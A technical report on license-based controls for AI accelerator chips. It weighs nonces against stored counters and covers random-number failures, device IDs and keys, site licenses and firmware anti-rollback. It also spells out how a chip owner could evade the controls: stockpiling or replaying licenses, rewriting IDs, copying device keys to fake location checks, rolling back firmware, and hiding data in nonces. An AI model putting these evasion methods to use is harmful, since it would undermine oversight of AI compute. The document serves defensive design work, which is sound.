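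How fast the owner can draw new nonces depends on when a block replaces its nonce. If the block does so after every wrong license, the owner can draw as fast as the block can reject licenses. If it keeps the same nonce until it accepts a license or loses power, the owner has to restart the chip for each draw, and every restart resets all the allowances to zero. Matches then can't accumulate, so the owner would need most of the blocks to match after the same restart, which is infeasible even with 64-bit nonces. A block should therefore keep its nonce after a wrong license. A 128-bit nonce adds only eight bytes per message compared with a 64-bit one, so a designer has little reason to use fewer bits.

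### When the random generator fails

These odds assume that the nonces are random. The best-documented case where they weren't comes from bank cards. When someone uses a chip card at a cash machine, the machine generates a 32-bit "unpredictable number" and the card computes a code from it, which the bank checks. *Chip and Skim* (Bond, Choudary and colleagues, 2012) examines a Maltese customer's disputed withdrawals from a machine in Majorca. In the bank's log, the first 17 bits of the unpredictable number stayed the same, and the other 15 were a counter that repeated every three minutes.

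A criminal with brief access to a card could therefore collect its codes for numbers that the machine would produce later, and use those codes the next day. Bond and colleagues call this a pre-play attack. They tested 22 cash machines near their Cambridge laboratory, and in 11 of them, five of the number's 32 bits appeared always to be zero. The card industry's conformance test had not caught such problems because it required only that four consecutive transactions have different numbers, and a plain counter always meets that requirement.

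In an AI license scheme, the issuer plays the role of the card. An owner who can predict a chip's next 100 nonces can request licenses for them while still approved, then keep the chip running after the issuer stops signing. No nonce has to repeat, so an evaluator who checks only for duplicates will miss this weakness.

Random-number generators in modern hardware can fail too. In October 2025, AMD disclosed that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the random-number instruction on its Zen 5 processors, including server models, could return zero too often while reporting success. The 64-bit form was not affected. If a chip built each nonce from four 32-bit values, and one value in ten were wrongly zero, then one nonce in 10,000 would be all zeros, assuming the errors were independent. An owner who got a license for the all-zero nonce could reuse it whenever the chip produced that nonce again. This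 would happen much more often if the errors came in clusters.

A mild bias in the random bits does little harm. If each bit is independently a 1 with probability 60%, two 128-bit nonces are about as likely to match as two perfectly random 121-bit numbers. At 90%, the equivalent length drops to 37 bits, which is far too short. Petrie suggests combining several random sources with XOR. This operation outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. The result is at least as unpredictable as the best source, as long as the sources are independent.

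Restarts need separate testing, because the owner of an AI chip can restart it whenever they like. Bond and colleagues warn about generators that return to a predictable state at power-up. Such a generator can produce a long sequence that looks random, then repeat it after the next restart. In a presentation on draft testing rules from the US standards agency NIST, Kelsey lists two data sets that a developer must always collect. The first is a million samples in a row, and the second is 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts. The second would expose a generator that keeps starting from the same state.

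A chip can also check its random number generator during operation. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the documentation for an open-source security chip, describes four health tests on the raw output of the noise source. One checks whether the source keeps repeating a value. The tests must use the raw output because later processing can make even a constant input look random.

A block that fails a health test should stop requesting licenses, which protects the issuer but leaves the owner with a block that can't get new ones. With 10,000 generators on a chip, even a one-in-a-million annual failure rate per generator would affect about 1% of chips each year. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, but thinks designers can control the risk as they do for other chip components.

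The issuer sees every nonce that honest owners send, so it can look for problems across many chips. *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) similarly looked for weak implementations in trillions of samples of cryptographic output from half a billion Android devices. Storing 3.65 × 10^13 nonces of 16 bytes would take about 580 terabytes. If the generators work, the chance of even one accidental duplicate among that many nonces is about 1 in 500 billion, so any duplicate would be a strong sign of a fault, unless an owner had sent the same request twice.

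An attacker who noticed a repeated challenge would load the old license and not report the flaw. The issuer would have to rely on honest owners of the same chip model to reveal it.

### Mistakes in handling the nonce

A good random number generator doesn't help if the chip mishandles the nonces it produces. Suppose a license takes a day to arrive by courier and the power fails in the meantime. The chip restarts with a new nonce, so the license, which answers the old one, is useless. An engineer might try to prevent this by saving the pending nonce in flash. The chip must then keep a record across restarts of whether it has already accepted a license for that nonce. An owner who can restore the flash to its earlier state can reuse the license after every restart, so the designer needs the protected memory that the nonce was meant to make unnecessary.

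The same mistake can happen without flash, because some kinds of reset clear only part of a chip's memory. If a reset clears the mark showing that a nonce has been used but leaves the nonce itself, the chip will accept the old license again. The chip should generate a new nonce after every kind of reset, before it accepts any license.

The nonce must also be inside the signed part of the license. If the issuer signs only the amount of work and attaches the nonce unsigned, the owner can put the current nonce on an old license and reuse it. A tester can catch this flaw by changing one bit of the nonce in a genuine license and checking that the chip rejects it.

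Bond and colleagues describe a related weakness in payment terminals. A terminal can't confirm that the card's code covers the number the terminal chose, so someone who controls the messages between the terminal and the bank can report a different number to the bank. An AI chip avoids this problem by checking the issuer's signature itself.

Leaving many nonces open at once lets an owner stockpile licenses again. A chip should request its next license before the current one runs out, or it will sit idle while it waits. With one open nonce and licenses that last 6.4 days, an owner who loses approval has at most the current license and one more, or about 12.8 days of work. With 100 open nonces, the owner could hold 640 days' worth of unused licenses.

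An owner could get a similar result with only one open nonce if the allowance had no ceiling. They could load a license, immediately request another, and repeat this for as long as the issuer kept granting them. A power failure would erase the accumulated allowance, but backup batteries could prevent that. Capping the allowance, perhaps at two licenses' worth, is a simple remedy.

The issuer should also limit how much work it approves for each chip in a given period. Bank cards have no comparable limit on how fast they answer, and Bond and colleagues estimate that a rigged payment terminal could collect more than 100 codes from a card in the 30 seconds a customer might normally wait.

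### License nonces in video streaming

Apple uses nonces when it authorizes software updates, but the closest deployed parallel to an AI chip license is probably PlayReady, Microsoft's system for controlling who can play films and other media. According to Microsoft's *License Persistence*, its server issues persistent licenses, which stay in permanent storage and can allow offline playback, and non-persistent licenses, which stay in working memory and last only for the current session.

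Microsoft's *License Nonce* explains that the player puts a random identifier in every license request. If the server sends only non-persistent licenses, it includes that identifier in each one, and the player rejects any license whose identifier doesn't match the one in its request. Without this check, an attacker could keep the right to play a film indefinitely by replaying a non-persistent license.

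A response that contains a persistent license also carries the nonce, but for a different reason. Without the nonce, an attacker could replay the response until it filled the device's storage and made the device unusable. An AI chip that stores licenses also needs protection against this, such as a limit on how many it will hold.

License servers can handle nonces routinely, as PlayReady's do, though a stolen film is worth much less than the stolen use of a data center. The defense failed in a rival system, Google's Widevine. In *Narrowbeer*, Roudot and Sabt (2025) repeatedly reused the same Widevine license on different desktop computers. They could do this because the software got its random numbers and the time from the computer, which the user controlled. Newer versions fix the flaw, according to their *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025). An AI chip whose firmware took random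 numbers from the host computer would have the same weakness, so the random number generator has to be inside the chip.

### What the exchange costs to run

A chip that uses nonces needs a response from the issuer every time it loses power, even if its last license had not run out. The IETF draft standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) notes a similar drawback for certificate requests, where getting a nonce adds a round trip to what was a single message.

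The wait for a new license might be a few seconds over an automatic connection, but it could be hours if a person has to carry files in and out of an isolated site. A chip that restarts monthly and waits four hours each time loses 48 hours a year, or about 0.5% of its running time. With a one-day wait, it loses 12 days, or about 3%. In a data center with 10,000 such chips, about 330 would restart on an average day, so someone would be carrying files almost constantly. The issuer could avoid this by putting a signing device on the site, but then one of the issuer's private keys would be on the attacker's premises.

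If the issuer's service is down when the power returns after a failure, the whole site stays off. Longer licenses don't prevent this, because a power failure wipes out whatever time is left on them.

The number of blocks also creates work for the issuer. After a power failure, 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 100 million licenses. An issuer that could sign 10,000 a second would take almost three hours to sign them all.

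The nonces also have to leave the site, which may worry an owner whose data center is deliberately cut off from the internet. Petrie estimates the output at about 10 kB, presumably per chip. At 16 bytes per nonce, 1,000 blocks would produce 16 kB, which is roughly consistent with that estimate, but 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kB.

These files are small, but their contents are impossible to inspect. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, so malicious circuitry on the chip could send out secrets disguised as nonces without a guard noticing. With 10,000 chips, 10,000 blocks per chip and two renewals a day, the nonces would amount to more than a terabyte a year, enough to hold the weights of a large AI model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring AI data centers without letting confidential data leave the site, even in encrypted form. Proving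 that a stream of nonces complied with such a rule would be hard.

A hash tree, a standard way of condensing a long list into one short digest, could reduce both the number of signatures and the amount of data. The chip would combine its 10,000 nonces into a 32-byte digest and export only that. The issuer would sign the digest once, and each block would receive the signature and 14 intermediate values, enough to confirm that the digest covers its nonce. This would cut the signatures from 100 million to 10,000 and the data from a terabyte a year to about 230 megabytes.

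Each block would have to accept a license only if the block's nonce was at its own fixed position in the tree. Otherwise an owner could put nonces from several chips under one digest and use a license meant for one chip on all of them. Each block would also need a hashing circuit, unless it already had one for checking signatures.

### Choosing between a counter and a nonce

| | Stored counter | Random nonce |
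|---|---|---|
| What the scheme relies on | Memory that the owner can't rewrite | A generator that the owner can't predict or influence |
| After a power failure | The chip loads a spare license | The chip waits for a new license |
| If the issuer is unreachable | The chip runs until its spare licenses are gone | The chip runs until its allowance is gone or the power fails |
| Data that must leave the site | None, if the issuer tracks the license numbers | 16 bytes per nonce, or one digest per chip |
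| Licenses an owner can stockpile | As many as the issuer signs in advance | One for each open nonce |
| Limit on the number of licenses | The supply of fuses, if the counter uses them | None |
| If a license file is lost | The issuer sends it again | The issuer sends it again, unless the chip has restarted |

Nonces are a better choice than counters against smuggling. A smuggler almost always has to switch a chip off to move it, and any licenses the previous owner saved then stop working. With a counter, the smuggler could ship the chip with a supply of unused licenses. Nonces also suit chips without protected memory to spare, and cloud data centers with a reliable connection to the issuer.

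A counter is better for an isolated site, especially one where each license takes hours to arrive or where the owner will not let random-looking data out. It may also be easier to trust, since Petrie concedes that a random generator's integrity is hard to verify, whereas anyone can test whether a counter ever goes down.

For that reason he also describes a block that builds its nonce from a block ID and a stored license counter. This nonce never repeats but is completely predictable, so the issuer has to refuse to sign for future values. The counter also uses up fuses, as any license counter does.

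Petrie recommends mixing different types of block on the same chip, so that a flaw in one type does not unlock the whole chip. But the chip needs nearly all of its blocks to work properly, so the owner of a mixed chip would face the operating drawbacks of both methods, which are a new exchange after every power failure and a limited supply of fuses.

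## Tying each license to one chip

A random nonce limits a license to one chip, because no other chip issued that nonce. But if a license relies only on a stored counter, an owner could clone it by loading it on 1,000 chips that have never used it. To prevent this, the signed part of the license includes a device ID, which the receiving chip compares with its own.

The owner must be able to read the device ID, as Petrie notes, because they have to tell the issuer which chip needs a license. But they must not be able to change the ID, or they could give 1,000 chips the same one and again run them all with one license. The firmware also has to read the ID from the chip's own circuits. If it got the ID from the host computer, the owner could supply the one that matched the license.

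A device ID is also useful when the license has a nonce. In Petrie's 2025 design, the license contains only the nonce, so the issuer can't tell which chip the nonce came from. An owner with 1,000 approved chips and 1,000 smuggled ones could send in nonces from the smuggled ones. If the issuer adds an approved chip's ID to each license, the smuggled chips will reject those licenses.

### Device IDs and device keys

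The device ID can be public. Someone who knows chip 7's ID can request a license for it, but the license will work only on chip 7.

A public number can't prove a chip's identity to a distant issuer, though, because any computer can send a message claiming to be chip 7. A certificate, which is the manufacturer's signed statement that a public key belongs to a genuine chip, is not enough by itself. Microchip's *Anti-Cloning Protection* points out that certificates are public, so a counterfeiter can copy one from a genuine device onto a clone. The device therefore also has to sign a nonce with the matching private key, which a clone would not have. In an AI chip, this private key is the device key.

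An issuer can sign licenses for listed IDs without device keys, but it needs the keys to rely on anything a chip reports, such as its location or firmware version.

| What the owner manages to do | Effect on the license check | Effect on messages to the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite device IDs | One license runs every chip with the same ID | A chip can claim another chip's ID, but its signature won't match the public key on the issuer's list |
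| Copy a device key | None, if the device ID stays fixed | Any machine with the key can pose as the chip |

O'Gara and colleagues describe how copying a chip's signing key could defeat location checks, in which the chip signs its answers to servers at known places. An owner who copied the key to another device could leave that device in an approved country to answer the servers while the real chip ran somewhere else.

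A designer could also compute the device ID from the public half of the device key, for example as a short digest. The owner then can't change the ID without changing the key, and the issuer doesn't need separate evidence that the two belong together. But a copied key can defeat both checks, because any chip that accepts it also gets the ID and the licenses tied to that ID.

### How long a random ID has to be

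If chips choose their IDs at random, some may match by accident. Among n chips with b-bit IDs, the expected number of matching pairs is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 ÷ 2^b.

Ten million chips form about 5 × 10^13 pairs. There are about 4.3 × 10^9 possible 32-bit IDs, so roughly 11,600 pairs would share an ID. With 64-bit IDs, the chance that even one pair shares an ID is about 3 in a million.

The 11,600 pairs would do little direct harm, since they involve about 0.2% of the chips and most would belong to owners who don't know each other. But they would make real clones much harder to find, because an issuer that looked for duplicate IDs would start with 11,600 false alarms.

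Short IDs are more dangerous if the owner can make a chip choose a new ID. Suppose the owner has licenses for 10,000 chips and an unlicensed chip that picks a new random 32-bit ID whenever someone clears its memory. About one pick in 430,000 will match a licensed ID. At one pick per second, finding a match takes five days on average, compared with 58 million years for a 64-bit ID. Whatever the ID length, the chip should choose its ID only once.

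A factory that numbers its chips in order avoids accidental matches, and 32 bits are enough for 4.3 billion chips. Different manufacturers need separate ranges. The numbers are predictable, but that doesn't matter for a public ID. Random IDs mainly suit chips that left the factory without an ID. Petrie suggests that such a chip generate one and keep it in secure memory.

### Where to keep the identity

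A printed serial number is the weakest kind of identity. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working dummy servers. Fox News reported that they also allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies before a government inspection.

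An ID stored in ordinary flash is not much better. The manufacturer could sign it to stop the owner from inventing a new one, but the owner could still copy chip 7's ID and its signature into 999 other chips.

Fuses are much harder to change. Many chips already have an Electronic Chip ID, which the factory burns into fuses before packaging. Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that this ID typically records the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector can read the ID through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

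Cankaya adds that someone with electrical access might corrupt the ID by burning more fuses, but could not set it to an arbitrary value. That still leaves a small gap in a license scheme. Chips from the same wafer may differ only in their coordinates, and changing column 3 to column 7 (011 to 111 in binary) takes a single burn. An owner might also burn every ID fuse on every chip, so that they all had the same ID of all ones.

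The manufacturer can disable further writing to these fuses, and the issuer can refuse to license any ID that no manufacturer assigned. The chip can also store a count of the unburned fuses in its ID, which takes only seven more fuses for a 64-bit ID. Burning another ID fuse lowers the true count, but an attacker can only raise the stored count, so the two will no longer match.

A device key can also be kept in fuses, if only the signing circuit can read them. The alternative is a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a number from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) describes the common type, which uses SRAM, a kind of working memory. When the power comes on, slight mismatches between transistors push each memory cell toward 0 or 1.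 The resulting pattern is different on every chip but stays mostly the same each time a given chip starts.

The pattern does not repeat perfectly, because temperature, voltage and aging flip some of the bits. If each bit had a 1% chance of flipping, a 256-bit number would be fully correct only about 8% of the time. A chip therefore needs error correction to get the same key every time it starts. If the pattern drifts too far to correct, the chip can no longer reproduce the key that identifies it, even if its owner is honest.

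The main advantage of a PUF is that the factory doesn't have to load a secret into the chip, so there is no list of secrets at the factory to steal. But some PUF schemes require a similar list elsewhere. All About Industries' *A Shared Digital Fingerprint for Enhanced Chip Security Right from Manufacturing* notes that a server usually has to store the expected responses. Petrie suggests PUFs as an option for security blocks that share a secret with the issuer, and in that design a thief who stole the issuer's list could forge licenses. If the chip instead uses its PUF to derive a device key pair, the issuer needs only the public key.

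| Place | Can the owner change the identity? | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flash | Yes, by copying another chip's | None in a license scheme |
| Readable fuses | Only by burning more of them, which a count can detect | Device ID |
| Fuses that only the signing circuit can read | Not without a physical attack | Device key |
| PUF | Not without a physical attack, but aging may change it | Device key, where the factory can't load secrets safely |

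### What current chips provide

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs already have device keys. Every H100 has a unique private key burned into its fuses, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the five-certificate chain that connects a GPU to NVIDIA's root key. The party checking the chain uses its own copy of the root certificate, so software on the owner's machine can't substitute another. That party also uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

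An issuer could use these keys to recognize individual GPUs, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that it is less clear how well the keys would resist an owner with laboratory equipment. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) says that NVIDIA's system doesn't serve someone renting a consumer card, and proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in its memory timing.

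Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside data-center chips, has much more detailed public documentation. Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to using it in some of their chips. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the group that maintains the design, describes how a chip gets its identity:

1. The factory burns a random 512-bit seed into the chip's fuses. The seed can come from the chip's own random generator or from an outside machine.
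2. At each cold start, the hardware unscrambles the seed with a key built into the circuit, derives the device key from the result, and erases the unscrambled seed.
3. During manufacturing, the chip sends out its public key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for it.

The factory is a weak point in this process. CHIPS Alliance warns that factory equipment could load the same seed into several chips, which would give them the same device key. Someone between the chip and the certificate machine could also submit their own public key. Caliptra 2.0 protects the integrity of the certificate requests, which version 1.0 alone did not.

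Caliptra follows the Trusted Computing Group's industry standard, *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), in which a chip combines its secret with a digest of the first code it runs to form an identity. That identity changes when the code changes, so a license should name the permanent factory identity instead. Otherwise, a routine firmware update could invalidate every license the owner had saved.

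An owner can also program up to 256 bits of their own random data into Caliptra's fuses, which gives the chip a second key, here called the local key. The local key protects an honest buyer if someone stole the chip's seed before delivery. In a license scheme, however, the owner may be the attacker. If licenses named the local key, the owner of a chip that the issuer had cut off could program new data and present the chip as a different one. The issuer should therefore accept only one local key at a time for each factory identity.

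### One license for a whole site

A data center with 10,000 chips would need more than half a million of Petrie's licenses a year. The issuer could instead sign one license that covers the whole site for, say, 10^19 clock cycles.

The license could list the device IDs it covers and give each chip a fixed share. At 8 bytes per ID, a list of 10,000 chips takes only 80 kB. Each chip finds its own ID and credits its share once, so extra copies of the file are useless. But a busy chip can't use the share of an idle one.

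Sharing the allowance requires a license server, a machine on the site that holds the total and signs small grants to chips as they need them. Each grant can include the chip's device ID and nonce, which is easy when the server is in the same building. The owner then gains nothing by copying a grant, so they would copy the server instead. If the server is ordinary software, they can duplicate its disk, including its signing key, and start two servers that each hand out 10^19 cycles. Restoring an old backup of one server has the same effect.

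The server therefore needs a key that the owner can't copy and a record that they can't roll back, just as a chip does. Because there is only one server, the issuer can afford better hardware for it and inspect it more often, but one successful copy would unlock the whole site.

The chips can limit the damage from a copied server. If the issuer's certificate for the server lists the site's device IDs, a copy can't license chips that aren't on the list. And if each chip accepts at most 2 × 10^15 cycles under one site license, the 10,000 chips can receive at most 2 × 10^19 in total, however many copies of the server exist. To enforce that limit, each chip has to keep its running total after a restart.

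A license for "any chip in pool 12" would be much weaker if the chips kept their pool number in rewritable memory, because the owner could write 12 into any number of chips. O'Gara and colleagues list a related problem as an open question, how to securely update a fixed group of connected chips when one breaks. The issuer could sign a new membership list with a higher version number. The server and the chips would then refuse any older list, as long as they kept the latest version number in memory that the owner couldn't roll back.

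### Finding duplicates in the issuer's records

The chip's owner has no access to the issuer's ledger. For each chip, the ledger could hold the device ID, the public key, the registered owner and the number of the last license. Ansari describes a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for nuclear material.

The list of genuine IDs would have to come from manufacturers. Cankaya thinks TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, almost certainly has one, and proposes that it publish a short digest of the list whenever it adds a batch. The digest would reveal no IDs, but if an insider later deleted smuggled chips from the list, the list would no longer match the published digest. The digest would not help detect a chip that was left off the list from the start.

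With such a ledger, the issuer can notice when two owners request licenses for the same ID, or when signed reports place one chip in two distant cities. It can also notice when an owner requests more licenses than one chip needs. A chip running all year needs only about 57 of Petrie's licenses, so a request for 100 suggests the owner is stockpiling or running a second chip.

However, the ledger records only what reaches the issuer. An owner who has rewritten the IDs of 999 chips to match chip 1,000's can request 57 licenses a year for chip 1,000, as an honest customer would, and copy each file to the other 999 without anything unusual appearing in the ledger.

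Nonces fix this because each of the 1,000 chips would need a separate license from the issuer. If the issuer allowed that ID only 57 licenses a year, the chips together could do only as much work as one licensed chip, so the owner would gain almost nothing by rewriting the IDs. This is a good reason to combine a device ID with nonces wherever the site can handle the extra messages.

Where it can't, inspectors can look for duplicates on the site. Suppose 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips share one ID. An inspector who reads the IDs of 50 random chips has about a 97% chance of seeing that ID at least twice. If the owner has instead given the chips 5,000 different IDs, each shared by two chips, the same sample has only about a 12% chance of containing a match, although a sample of 500 would almost certainly contain one. An owner who can rewrite IDs can restore the originals before a visit, so the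 inspector should arrive unannounced.

An issuer that finds a duplicate ID can't tell from that alone which chip is genuine. TechInsights' *PUFs Generate Native Keys to Secure SoCs* gives the example of a company that loads IDs without a secure factory, later finds several chips reporting the same ID, and can't identify the real one. If the issuer cut off every chip using that ID, it would punish an honest owner, and a competitor could cause this deliberately by sending requests under someone else's ID.

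When two chips claim the same identity, the issuer can usually use device keys to tell which is genuine. It sends both chips a nonce (a random number used only once), which a chip can sign correctly only if it has the genuine chip's key. If both sign correctly, someone has copied the key and the issuer has to inspect the chips.

### Replacing and repairing chips

When a chip fails, the owner installs a replacement with a different ID and needs licenses for it. The issuer should first check that the new ID is on the manufacturer's list and that no other owner has registered it. The issuer should then mark the old ID as retired and never license it again.

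The owner might be lying about the failure and keep the old chip running until its saved licenses run out. That takes 12.8 days if the issuer allows two at a time and 128 days if it allows 20. An issuer that permits large reserves should ask for the old chip back or for proof that it was destroyed.

Intel's commercial licensing program, Intel On Demand, had to handle similar cases. Lenovo's guide to the program covers the processor's identification number and the replacement of licenses. The program offers limited evidence about long-term operation because Intel appears to have abandoned it. Tom's Hardware reported that the code repository was archived in November 2025.

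A repair that keeps the chip but replaces its memory is riskier. If the record of used licenses was in that memory, the new part starts from zero and the chip will accept all its old licenses again. The issuer can prevent this with a signed message that contains the device ID and sets the record to the last license number in the ledger. The chip should not run until it receives this message. The message should include a new nonce from the chip, or the owner could reuse the message to reset the record after a later repair.

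Someone may also copy a chip's key while it is away for repair. CHIPS Alliance warns that Caliptra's local key doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for instance at a repair center. If there are unused fuses left, programming them with new random data gives the chip a new local key. But the issuer can't rely on the factory key alone to authenticate the new key, because a thief who has the seed can use the factory key too. The issuer should register the new local key while someone it trusts has the chip in hand, and then reject the old one. If no fuses are left, the safest choice is to retire the identity and replace the chip.

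## Stopping a return to older firmware

Secure boot blocks firmware that the manufacturer never signed, but an owner may be able to avoid the license checks by installing an older version with a genuine signature. Every version from before the licensing scheme runs the chip without a license, and a later version might have a flaw in its license check that someone has since found.

Firmware signatures don't normally expire. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, part of the documentation for its car computers, points out that obsolete files would still pass secure boot, so the chip must check their version separately. The manufacturer could instead make the chip reject the key that signed the old firmware, but that would also block the current version if the same key signed it.

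### The check at start-up

The manufacturer puts a security version number in each firmware image. Unlike an ordinary version number, it rises only when older versions must no longer run. Anti-rollback fuses in the chip record the lowest number it will accept, here called the minimum. At every start, the chip does the following:

1. It copies the firmware into its own memory and checks the signature, which covers the security version number as well as the code.
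2. It compares that number with the minimum and halts if the number is lower.
3. If the signed image calls for a higher minimum, the chip burns more fuses and reads them back to confirm the change.
4. It runs the firmware.

The code for these steps has to be in read-only memory, or the owner could replace it. The signature check comes first because step 3 is irreversible. If the chip burned fuses for an unsigned file, anyone who could write to its flash memory could raise the minimum version above every real release, and the chip would never start again.

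The chip must accept a firmware image whose number equals the minimum, or it couldn't restart with the firmware it was already running. License IDs need a stricter comparison, because a license with the same ID as the last one is a replay.

CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* applies this method to chips that contain Caliptra, the open security block for data-center chips. It assumes an attacker who controls the flash memory, the recovery interface or the server that delivers firmware, which is roughly an AI chip owner's position. The chip rejects old firmware at installation and checks the version again at start-up. An attacker can avoid the installation check by writing directly to flash, so that check mostly protects honest owners from mistakes, and only the start-up check can stop an attacker.

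Each increase in the minimum firmware version uses up at least one fuse, as when fuses count licenses. A power cut during the burn can't lower the minimum, and the chip finishes the burn at its next start. For some fields, CHIPS Alliance recommends storing three copies of each bit and counting the bit as burned if any copy is burned. This works because fuses are much more likely to fail to burn than to burn by themselves. If each fuse had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing to burn, all three copies of a bit would fail about once in a billion.

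In version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance allots 128 bits to the security version number of Caliptra's own firmware. Version 1.1 had two fields, according to CHIPS Alliance, with 32 bits for the first updatable code that runs and 128 for the main firmware. The anti-rollback specification adds 128 bits for the signed list of the chip's other firmware, and optional 32-bit fields for individual components. How long a field lasts depends on how often the manufacturer raises the minimum:

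| Field | Possible increases | Raised every month | Raised every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits, one copy | 128 | 10.7 years | 32 years |
| 32 bits, one copy | 32 | 2.7 years | 8 years |
| 32 bits, three copies | 10 | 10 months | 2.5 years |

When the fuses run out, the chip keeps enforcing the last minimum but can't block any version released after that. If one of those versions has a flaw, the owner can keep using it for the life of the chip. A release that set the minimum to 128 by mistake would use up the whole field in one start. Caliptra also has a fuse field that sets the highest number the chip will accept for the signed list, presumably to prevent such a mistake.

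### When to raise the minimum

Raising the minimum firmware version soon after a release gives attackers less time to exploit old flaws, but it also stops the owner from going back if the new release doesn't work. An owner with 10,000 chips would sensibly try an update on a few of them first, and might find after a week that it crashes under heavy load.

NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* covers Jetson, a line of small computers for robots and similar devices. When a Jetson starts with a newer security version, it burns fuses to record that version. CHIPS Alliance's specification lets some images carry two numbers, their own version and the minimum version the device should accept. A release numbered 10 might set the minimum at 7, letting the owner go back to 7, 8 or 9. Once the manufacturer is confident in version 10, a later release can raise the minimum to 10.

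oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version* describes an interface for Intel devices in which the user installs a firmware image and then raises the minimum allowed version with a separate command. This suits owners who want protection against outside attackers, but an owner who wanted to avoid licenses would skip the command. The signed image should therefore set the minimum, and the chip should apply it automatically.

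Until the minimum allowed version rises, the owner can choose whichever allowed release has the weakest license check. Suppose each release had an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that let someone skip the check. The chance that at least one allowed release had such a flaw would be about 10% with two releases and 40% with ten. Real releases share most of their code, so their flaws aren't independent, but the example shows why it's risky to let the minimum lag far behind the latest release.

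The owner can also exploit a flaw in a release they have never installed. For example, if a chip's minimum is release 5 and release 7 fixes a flaw in release 6, the owner can wait until the flaw becomes public and then upgrade to release 6 instead of 7. An owner who hopes someone will find a flaw therefore has a reason to put off every update. Petrie warns that one vulnerable release could remain exploitable indefinitely in this way. He recommends testing each release thoroughly and raising the minimum whenever a fix comes out.

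### Parts that escape the check

A device often keeps a second copy of its firmware in case an update fails. If the chip doesn't check this recovery copy against the minimum allowed version, an owner can deliberately damage the main copy and boot an old recovery copy that has no license check. The chip therefore has to check both copies. But if the minimum rises while the recovery copy is still old, the chip will reject that copy when the main one fails, so the update should replace and test both copies before raising the minimum.

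Jetson handles this by using the lower of the two copies' version numbers to decide whether to burn fuses. This prevents an honest owner from getting locked out of the recovery copy, but it also lets an owner keep the minimum firmware version low forever by never updating that copy. A license chip could use the same rule if its firmware also rejected licenses until the minimum had risen.

Chips also have several processors, each with its own firmware. Even if every component passes its own version check, an owner might combine a new license checker with an old part that gives it the wrong clock count. Jetson doesn't have enough fuses to give every component its own field, so NVIDIA puts the minimum versions of the later components in one signed table. The chip checks the table's version against 128 fuse bits, then checks the components against the table. One fuse field can protect many components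 this way, as long as NVIDIA raises the table's version whenever it changes one of their minimum versions.

A chip can also require an exact combination of components by checking each against a digest in one signed list. The list needs its own rollback protection, or the owner could install an older list that allowed a weaker component. CHIPS Alliance gives its optional component list a version number for this reason. But a component without an assigned fuse field skips its individual check, and the chip only logs a warning. This keeps new components from stopping the chip, but it would be a poor default for any component that counts work or checks licenses.

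A chip may also have a switch that turns rollback protection off. In Caliptra, this is a single fuse meant for chips in development or manufacturing. An owner who managed to burn it could then run any old signed version. Jetson does not automatically raise the minimum version until someone burns a fuse to enable this. That is safer against tampering once the fuse is burned, but the protection never starts if the manufacturer forgets to burn it. For AI chips, the factory should burn any enabling fuse before sale, and chips for customers should have no fuse that disables the check.

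Resale is less of a problem. Caliptra's minimum firmware version stays the same when a device changes owners, so a smuggler can't lower it by registering a new owner.

### What happened on Android phones

The best evidence on how manufacturers use rollback protection comes from phones. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) studied the trusted applications on Android phones, which are small signed programs that run in a protected part of the processor and handle jobs such as checking fingerprints and enforcing film licenses. The phone's ordinary software chooses which file to load, so an attacker who controls that software can supply an old version with a genuine signature, which a version counter is supposed to block.

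Researchers collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Transsion, which together had more than 65% of the Android market. The images contained 35,541 copies of trusted applications, 2,582 of which had at least one of 37 known vulnerabilities. The manufacturers had raised a version counter only 190 times, and 22 of those increases blocked a vulnerable version. On the newest firmware, 29 of the 51 models could still load vulnerable applications, 265 in total.

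Busch and colleagues then tried this on three fully updated phone models and loaded all 21 of the vulnerable applications they tried. In two cases they also took control of the outdated application. One of the phones refused another old application whose counter Samsung had raised, so the mechanism worked where Samsung had used it.

Many of the failures were organizational:

- Only Samsung used the counters at all. One of the systems that Xiaomi used had no place for a counter in its application files.
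- Where a counter increase did block a vulnerable version, it came an average of 99 days after the public announcement of the flaw.
- Manufacturers removed some applications from later firmware without blocking the old files, which the phones would still load.
- One Xiaomi phone accepted a vulnerable application from a different model, which its own firmware had never included.

The closest case to an AI chip license is a film-licensing application on Samsung phones. Samsung fixed a vulnerability in the application on both the Galaxy A10 and S10, but raised the counter only on the A10. An attacker who noticed the increase could infer that the old version had a serious flaw and look for it on other models. To avoid this, manufacturers would have to raise the counter on all affected products together, before announcing the flaw.

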